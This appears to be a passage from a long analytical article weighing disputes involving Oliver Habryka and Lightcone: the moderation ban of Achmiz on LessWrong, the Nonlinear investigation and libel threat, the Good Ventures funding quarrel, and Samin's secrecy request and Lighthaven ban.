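In the comments on Davis's essay, Habryka said it was "not at all my position" that the trouble with Achmiz was hurt feelings. He had explained earlier that he could cope with open disdain, but that it wore him down to read a comment as a sneer and then hear its author deny that it was one.

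Davis had evidence against Habryka's claim that open contempt would have been fine. In July 2025 he had openly accused the moderators of pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", and Habryka warned him that such language would get him banned on other threads. Habryka may simply want people to be civil, which is an ordinary rule, but that rule would also forbid open contempt.

Vaniver, a member of Lightcone's board who weakly supported the ban, gave a fuller defence of it. He believed that the Royal Society, the English scientific society founded in the seventeenth century, succeeded partly because its members took manners seriously and kept each other willing to take part. He said that truth was still the aim, but that driving people away did harm, and Davis and Achmiz seemed to him to give that harm no weight. Davis denied this, and thought the experimental method was more likely to explain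 the Society's success. Vaniver conceded that his case relied mostly on one historian.

A former head of the Center for Applied Rationality took an intermediate position. This commenter had found Achmiz clearly valuable and would have told people who disliked him to bar him from their own posts. Even so, the commenter thought Habryka was right to act, because the moderators were losing time and morale at a rate they couldn't sustain and had failed to find another solution they could accept. This is the most convincing defence of the ban, and it doesn't depend on any theory of sneering. Habryka had made much the same point, writing that a huge fraction of the announcement amounted to "I am not dealing with this anymore".

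Habryka's wish to be finished with the subject caused another dispute. The announcement invited users to write posts disagreeing with moderators' decisions. Soon afterwards, a user called Sting asked in a post which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed the post from the site's listings and turned it into a comment on the announcement. He said that moving threads was routine, and that a string of separate posts would take him another hundred hours. Davis looked through 80 unlisted posts and found no comparable case. The move broke the spirit of Habryka's invitation, and Sting's question about his evidence was fair. But the move was not a general ban on dissent, since Davis's far harsher essay was still up in June 2026, with Habryka replying underneath.

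### Author moderation

Wei Dai is a long-standing user whose critical comments Habryka admires. During the 2025 dispute, Dai returned to the 2018 post that had announced author moderation and argued that authors should not have the power to bar people at all.

Critics of the rule worry that authors are biased judges of their own critics. Davis wrote that someone whose evidence has just been refuted will be tempted to call the objection a nitpick. If the author deletes the comment or bars the critic, readers may never learn that the post contains a mistake. As an alternative, Achmiz proposed an "ignore" button that would hide his comments from an author who didn't want them but leave them visible to everyone else.

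Arnold had defended author moderation in 2023. He argued that people will stop writing for the site if they don't enjoy it, and that some commenters are unbearable to one author and harmless to another. Barred critics can still write their own posts. He accepted that writing a separate post is less convenient and that fewer people will see the criticism, but thought keeping authors motivated mattered more. He made an exception for posts that try to change the norms of the whole site, and thought everyone should be able to comment on those.

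Davis's and Dai's criticisms conflict. Davis supports author moderation, and his main practical argument is that it made the site-wide ban on Achmiz unnecessary. Eight users had already barred Achmiz from their posts. If Dai's view had prevailed, those users could not have done so, and the case for a site-wide ban would have been stronger.

Habryka thought author moderation had failed with Achmiz because Achmiz publicly criticised people who used it. Davis replied that barring someone from your posts shouldn't stop them from discussing the ban elsewhere. He also thought the moderators could have done more to publicise the tool, and one commenter on his essay had not known it existed. But the 2,000-karma threshold weakens Davis's argument, because a newcomer whose post reached the front page could not bar Achmiz from it, and newcomers are probably the people a hostile comment is most likely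 to put off. Lowering the threshold would have been a milder step to try before a three-year ban.

Dai and Habryka disagree about whether too much or too little moderation is the worse mistake. Dai thinks critics already get little credit when they are right and look foolish in public when they are wrong, so discouraging quick, low-effort criticism will reduce the amount of criticism without improving its quality. Habryka wrote that Achmiz's style, left unchecked, had a real chance of "basically just killing the site". He also says that he and other frequent critics comment more when they don't have to deal with threads like Achmiz's.

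Habryka also believes that a forum's culture needs "someone with taste, who trusts their own judgments on matters of culture". Davis compared this with Habryka's statement that it is "hard and bad" to try to control culture centrally. The two views are consistent if Habryka means to impose his taste sparingly, but users can't hold him to that, and whether it works depends on how good his taste is.

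The evidence on either side is mostly personal testimony, which is believable but roughly balanced. One former lurker attributed about an eighth of their decision to drift away to fear of Achmiz, and another user reported commenting more since the ban. On the other side, one respected commenter announced that they were quitting in protest, and another wrote in 2026 that the site had become less useful over the past year, but was unsure how much the ban had contributed.

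Neither Habryka's announcement nor Davis's essay compares threads with and without Achmiz by how much people posted or how often critics found real errors. Lightcone has the data to attempt the first of these comparisons. Vaniver had suggested letting users vote on whether to exile someone, as the ancient Athenians did, and admitted that without such a vote the moderators couldn't claim that most users wanted Achmiz gone.

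### Private messages and drafts

Samin, whose wider dispute with Habryka began elsewhere, raised a concern about LessWrong administrators' ability to read users' private messages and unpublished drafts. In reply, Habryka described an internal policy on access and admitted that no special technical safeguard enforces it.

Staff access to the database is common on small websites, because somebody has to be able to fix it. The privacy of votes on LessWrong also depends on staff restraint. Habryka says the team looks at votes only when investigating abuse such as mass downvoting or fake accounts. But he takes part in many of the arguments on the site, and a policy protects users only as long as the staff follow it, so it would be safer to draft a complaint about Lightcone somewhere else.

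## Habryka's manner and conduct in disputes

Habryka banned Achmiz partly for wearing people out in arguments, and some people say much the same of Habryka. In November 2025 Samin wrote that Habryka "puts personal conflicts above shared goals". The same month Jonathan Claybrough, a board member of two AI safety organisations, called one of Habryka's private replies rude. An EA Forum commenter thought Habryka seemed "frustrated with most people who fund anything" outside Lightcone's circle.

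Habryka mostly explains why he criticises people in public, not his tone. He had concerns about FTX before it collapsed but didn't share them widely because he felt intimidated. In 2023 he called this one of the worst mistakes of his career. He now wants people to share far more negative information about each other, and he trusts readers to cope with accusations that may turn out to be wrong. He also blames secrecy for most of his community's big failures in recent years. This explains why he is quick to speak up, but he could speak up just as often and be more polite.

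### The Nonlinear investigation

Nonlinear is a small charity in the effective altruism movement. Ben Pace, who managed Lightcone's old offices, heard complaints about it in early 2023 when two of its founders asked to visit. He spent six months investigating the experiences of two former employees and published their allegations on 7 September 2023. By Habryka's count, Lightcone's staff spent about a thousand hours on the investigation.

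Pace had agreed on a publication date with his sources, and he told Nonlinear about the planned post less than a week before that date. About 60 hours before publication, he spoke to the founders for three hours. They told him that several claims were false and asked for a week to collect evidence, but Lightcone refused. The day before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing member of the community, read a draft and warned of more errors, some of which Pace fixed. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted another claim, and Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post.

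Nonlinear published its full reply in December 2023. A few days later TracingWoodgrains, the blogger who later joined the argument over Manifest, attacked Lightcone's process in *Effective Aspersions*. He argued that only five people had been present for most of the serious incidents, and that Lightcone had spent a thousand hours avoiding three of those people. In his view, no number of hours makes a story ready to publish while new evidence contradicting it is still arriving.

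Habryka had defended the refusal to wait on the day Pace published. He gave several reasons:

- Pace's sources feared retaliation. They could ask employers and friends for help more easily once the accusations were public, so the most dangerous time was when Nonlinear had the post and nobody else did.
- A week's delay would cost Lightcone about 40 hours of work, because nobody can concentrate on anything else while such a post is pending.
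- Each request to wait or check sounds reasonable, but together they stop most people from publishing criticism at all.
- Some people are good at talking their critics round. Habryka had heard of several people who meant to warn others about FTX's founder, spoke to him first, and somehow came away disarmed.

The fear of retaliation is the most serious of these, though one commenter pointed out that publishing on time doesn't prevent retaliation either. The 40 hours are a poor excuse, since they are about 4 percent of the time Lightcone had already spent. Another critic thought Lightcone's inability to work on anything else was a sign that it was too invested to judge the evidence well. The worry about manipulation doesn't fit the facts very well, because Pace had already talked to the founders for three hours and still wanted to publish. He could have accepted their documents without talking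 to them again.

Pace had a better reason for publishing on time. He said most of what Nonlinear offered to show him wouldn't have changed his mind, because much of his evidence didn't come from the employee whose honesty the founders disputed. That may justify not delaying his overall judgement, but he could still have cut or softened the claims Nonlinear said it could disprove. Habryka later agreed that one claim Greenberg had tried to correct was substantially wrong.

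Habryka challenged TracingWoodgrains to ask any experienced investigative reporter whether his standard was realistic. They wrote a hypothetical case together and recorded opposite predictions, and TracingWoodgrains then put the case to three journalists. Katie Herzog said she would have delayed publication. Helen Lewis of *The Atlantic* said she wouldn't have let a deadline push her into publishing a story she was unhappy with, but she called the request for more time a judgement call. Jesse Singal said his decision would depend on how well the group could support its denials, and that he would press it for specifics. TracingWoodgrains later told Habryka that all three had disagreed with Lightcone's decision. That overstates what Singal said, and Herzog and Singal were also TracingWoodgrains's bosses. Still, none of the three endorsed publishing on schedule, so the result was worse for Habryka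 than he had expected.

TracingWoodgrains also pointed to a fairer process that Habryka knew firsthand. In 2022 a community panel investigated accusations against a meetup organiser whom Habryka had helped to ban from an event. The panel's principles called for telling an accused person promptly and letting him present evidence. At the organiser's request, the panel left allegations it couldn't substantiate out of its report.

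### The libel threat and Habryka's own part

Shortly before publication, Emerson Spartz, one of Nonlinear's founders, emailed Habryka that Nonlinear would sue Pace and Lightcone for the maximum damages the law allowed if Lightcone published the post "as is". Habryka publicly quoted the email and called it an attempt at intimidation. He said Lightcone could afford to defend itself but Pace's sources could not, although Spartz had threatened only Pace and Lightcone.

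Habryka also argued that a simple delay was not an option, because Spartz had demanded changes to the text in his email. Spartz replied that he had only wanted the week's delay, and that Habryka had quoted him out of context. The sentence can be read either way, and several others read it as Habryka did. But the order of events weakens Habryka's argument. According to TracingWoodgrains, Lightcone had already refused the delay before the threat, so the threat can explain only why Lightcone didn't reconsider.

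They disagreed about the law too. Habryka thought a suit had little chance, because Pace had been careful to say which claims came from sources. TracingWoodgrains, then a law student, answered that in American law someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as the person who first made it, even if they name the source. He took no position on whether the post was libellous, but he thought a threat to sue was a legitimate response to people who were about to do you serious harm and wouldn't look at your evidence.

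When the argument resumed in December, Habryka played down his own role, saying he had made only high-level decisions, such as how much time to spend on the investigation, and that Pace knew far more about the fact-checking. He asked TracingWoodgrains to stop attributing his statements to Pace, and TracingWoodgrains corrected the wording. Habryka's distinction is fair for individual claims, but it doesn't cover the refusal to wait, which *Effective Aspersions* attributes to both men and which Habryka had defended at length.

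Habryka then called *Effective Aspersions* premature and wrote that, since Pace was working on a response, it was "clearly the right call to wait a week or two". Commenters pointed out that Nonlinear had asked him for the same thing. Even someone who disagreed with much of the essay found his objection "pretty weird". Habryka admitted that his two positions seemed "at least somewhat contradictory" and offered to explain them after Pace had replied.

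A possible explanation is that TracingWoodgrains had no frightened sources to protect and so could wait without doing much harm. Habryka also had a reasonable complaint, since TracingWoodgrains had shown him only one section in advance. TracingWoodgrains said this was the section with new information and the rest came from their public arguments.

Pace had written that he hoped to respond to Nonlinear within the week but wasn't committing to a deadline. Three months later, a commenter noted that no response had appeared and concluded that TracingWoodgrains had been right not to wait for one.

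### Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy

Habryka has a financial stake in his quarrel with Good Ventures, because it used to fund Lightcone and stopped. In spring 2025 he explained his criticism on Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton's podcast, in an episode called *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. They posted the episode on the EA Forum on 2 May as *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*.

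Habryka says that until recently Good Ventures almost never refused a grant that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. He says Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which narrowed what the staff could recommend. They could recommend a good project with little risk of embarrassment only if the low risk was obvious, because they didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

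The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided, and *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* adds that Habryka was unhappy about this too. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

Part of what he says has some independent support. In late 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team confirmed that Good Ventures didn't think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. The staff member thought critics exaggerated the restriction, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and promising projects were scarcer than funding.

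Habryka replied that other donors made little difference, because Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. The staff member said this was untrue and gave an example of a project with substantial outside funding. Habryka estimated that Open Philanthropy deserved credit for about $10 million a year of that funding, while Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on its advice, so it would take about three such projects to bring other donors' share to 5 percent. He offered to bet that Good Ventures' share was more than 90 percent, and told the staff member that it was "bad form" to dismiss his claim so flatly. His calculation is reasonable, but it depends on his guess that Open Philanthropy deserved half the credit for the outside money. It also covers all of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, and he conceded that Good Ventures' share could be much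 lower in AI policy, the staff member's field.

Habryka was just as blunt with Moskovitz himself. Moskovitz had defended dropping some unusual causes, apparently including research on whether AI systems could be conscious. Habryka told him that Moskovitz had every right to care about his own reputation, but that his judgement of what would hurt effective altruism was not "remotely accurate". He wrote that a movement had "pretty seriously lost its path" if it wouldn't ask whether the minds it hoped to control had moral value.

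Moskovitz thought "PR" was the wrong term for the problem. Controversial grants also took up his time and energy, because somebody has to make the decisions, persuade people and defend the results. He was glad for other donors to fund such work and wanted them to share that burden.

Moskovitz also objected to the rationalist community itself. He blamed its "decoupling norms", meaning the habit of judging an idea separately from the people and views associated with it, for allowing things he disliked. He wrote that he couldn't control which norms effective altruists chose, "but I can control whether I fuel it". If that is his reason, Habryka's account leaves out something important. A donor can refuse to support a community because he thinks it tolerates bad behaviour, whether or not anyone would blame him for it. In the dispute over Manifest, many people without a foundation to protect had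 similar objections.

Moskovitz added that Open Philanthropy's staff were not a "homogenous blob of opinions". Many of them agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him.

Outsiders had trouble following these disputes. One thought a "Cold War between Good Ventures and Lightcone" explained why comments from both sides were so hostile. This commenter lived half a world away and expected to have details wrong, but credited Habryka with making his views easy to find. Another, in May 2025, found Moskovitz's comments oblique and confusing.

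Some of that vagueness was deliberate. A commenter on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* quoted a funder, apparently Moskovitz, who had decided to explain less because critics used every explanation as a new target. The funder described the attitude in effective altruism as "give an inch, fight a mile". Habryka wants funders to be more open, but if many critics argue as persistently as he does, they may be making funders less open.

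### Samin's request

Samin's dispute with Habryka began with a conversation at Lighthaven. Both were helping with a project that also involved a third party, whom neither has publicly named. Samin described some of the third party's plans, hoping that Habryka would coordinate with them. Samin knew there was some friction, but not how much. Habryka had a low opinion of the third party and didn't want them to gain power.

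According to *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, Samin messaged Habryka on Slack soon after leaving and asked him not to act on what he had heard "outside of this enabling you to chat to/coordinate with them". Habryka answered a week later, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". He said he wouldn't make the information public but would take it into account in his plans. He had already told some people.

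In the long argument that followed, Habryka explained himself in about 2,000 words. He and Samin still disagree about what the request was. Samin says he only asked Habryka not to use the information against the third party, which he thought was a smaller favour than keeping it secret. Habryka thought Samin wanted him to promise never to use it in any way that would hurt the third party's interests, even in private planning. He said he had no idea how to keep such a promise, since he couldn't forget what he knew when he made decisions.

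The quoted messages mostly support Habryka's reading. The original request ruled out every use except coordination. Samin later wrote that Habryka could consider the information in his plans "insofar as these considerations are not hurting their interests or whatever", which is still a very broad condition.

Samin also had a basis for fearing what Habryka might do. Habryka had sketched a hypothetical in which he told a colleague about the third party's plans, and the two of them decided to hurry up with a post saying that someone there had low integrity and to alert the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement. Samin took this to mean that Habryka would use the information to do harm whenever he got the chance. Habryka denied this repeatedly and with growing irritation, saying he had only declined to promise that he never would. One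 commenter said that Habryka had described one case in which he would share the information, and Samin had taken it as a rule for every case. Samin answered that the whole point of sharing in this case was to hurt the third party.

Neither man has reported any harm from it. Habryka says he has treated the information as sensitive, and Samin doesn't know of any time he used it against the third party. Habryka did talk to them, as Samin had hoped, but didn't change his mind.

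### Habryka's rule about secrets

If someone tells Habryka something and only then asks him to keep it secret, his policy is to do so if he would have agreed before hearing it. If he would have refused, the other person can offer him something in return for secrecy. If they offer nothing, he makes no firm promise but tries to respect their wishes when that is easy to do. For example, he might tell his team but not post it online.

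The rule stops people from telling Habryka something first and then getting him to accept terms he would have refused in advance. If he always accepted terms afterwards, anyone who expected a refusal could do this, and his right to refuse would have no effect. Samin's request failed under this rule because Habryka would have turned it down in advance, preferring not to hear the information at all.

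This is a sensible rule, but Habryka applied it badly. He later said that he might have kept the matter private if Samin had recognised that doing so was a burden and owed him "a really small favor". Samin replied that this would have worked, and that he hadn't offered anything because he thought Habryka objected to secrets on principle. Habryka admitted that he had never explained the whole procedure in their messages, and said he had doubted that such a deal would work with Samin. The dispute might have ended if Habryka had been friendlier in his first reply and said what he wanted in return.

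Part of Samin's disappointment came from *planecrash*, a long online novel co-written by Yudkowsky. Its most honourable characters don't use information against people who shared it in order to cooperate. Habryka hadn't read it. Vaniver, the Lightcone board member, had read it and thought that even in the novel the norm required agreement in advance. He compared Samin's request to "Can I tell you something, and you won't get mad?", a question that doesn't bind anyone. Several other commenters found it odd to hold Habryka to the standards of a novel.

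Pace thought that Samin had mistaken Habryka for the third party's ally and then asked him to behave like one. The mistake puzzled Pace even more after Samin told him privately who the third party was. Pace also said that Habryka keeps many secrets from him, including some that nobody had explicitly asked Habryka to keep. Pace and Vaniver both have ties to Lightcone, but Pace is well placed to know whether Habryka keeps secrets from him.

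Claybrough called the reply rude and thought "sorry but no" would have been enough. He didn't find the request unreasonable, because he would have read it as asking for reasonable effort, not perfect compliance. Joern Stoehler, another commenter, thought Habryka might have been right not to make the promise without getting something in return, but was now slightly more wary of talking in front of him. Someone who had been through several conflicts with Habryka called him "a rather good counterparty" who took extreme care to act in good faith. This person had mixed feelings about Habryka gaining power, but only because their values differed.

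Habryka suspected that Samin had written the post in retaliation, which Samin denied. He also complained that Samin had given him only about three hours on a Saturday night to comment on a draft. That is much less time than Nonlinear got. Habryka said that Samin could have chosen not to ask him at all, but objected that such a short consultation shouldn't give an author any confidence. Nonlinear could have said something similar about its three-hour call.

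### Samin's ban from Lighthaven

The commenter who praised Habryka's good faith thought it remarkable that Samin could criticise him while staying at Lighthaven without fearing retaliation. Samin replied that he hadn't been confident there would be no retaliation, but had ignored the possibility.

Samin later added a note to *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* saying that Lightcone had banned him from the campus. He could understand Lightcone keeping him out of its own events if it expected any dealings with him to blow up. He objected to the ban covering other people's events, because he has to spend hours explaining why he is on Lightcone's ban list. He says the list also includes people barred from the site by restraining orders, while a well-known online campaigner for faster AI development, who has called the community enemy territory, still comes to events there.

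Samin's note doesn't include the date of the ban or Lightcone's reasons for it, so readers can't tell from it whether the ban was a punishment for the post. His complaint about being banned from other people's events is stronger. When critics objected to Hanania, a member of Lightcone's team answered that tenants should have wide freedom to choose their speakers. But tenants can't invite Samin, and Lightcone needs a better reason to override a tenant's choice than to decline to invite him itself.
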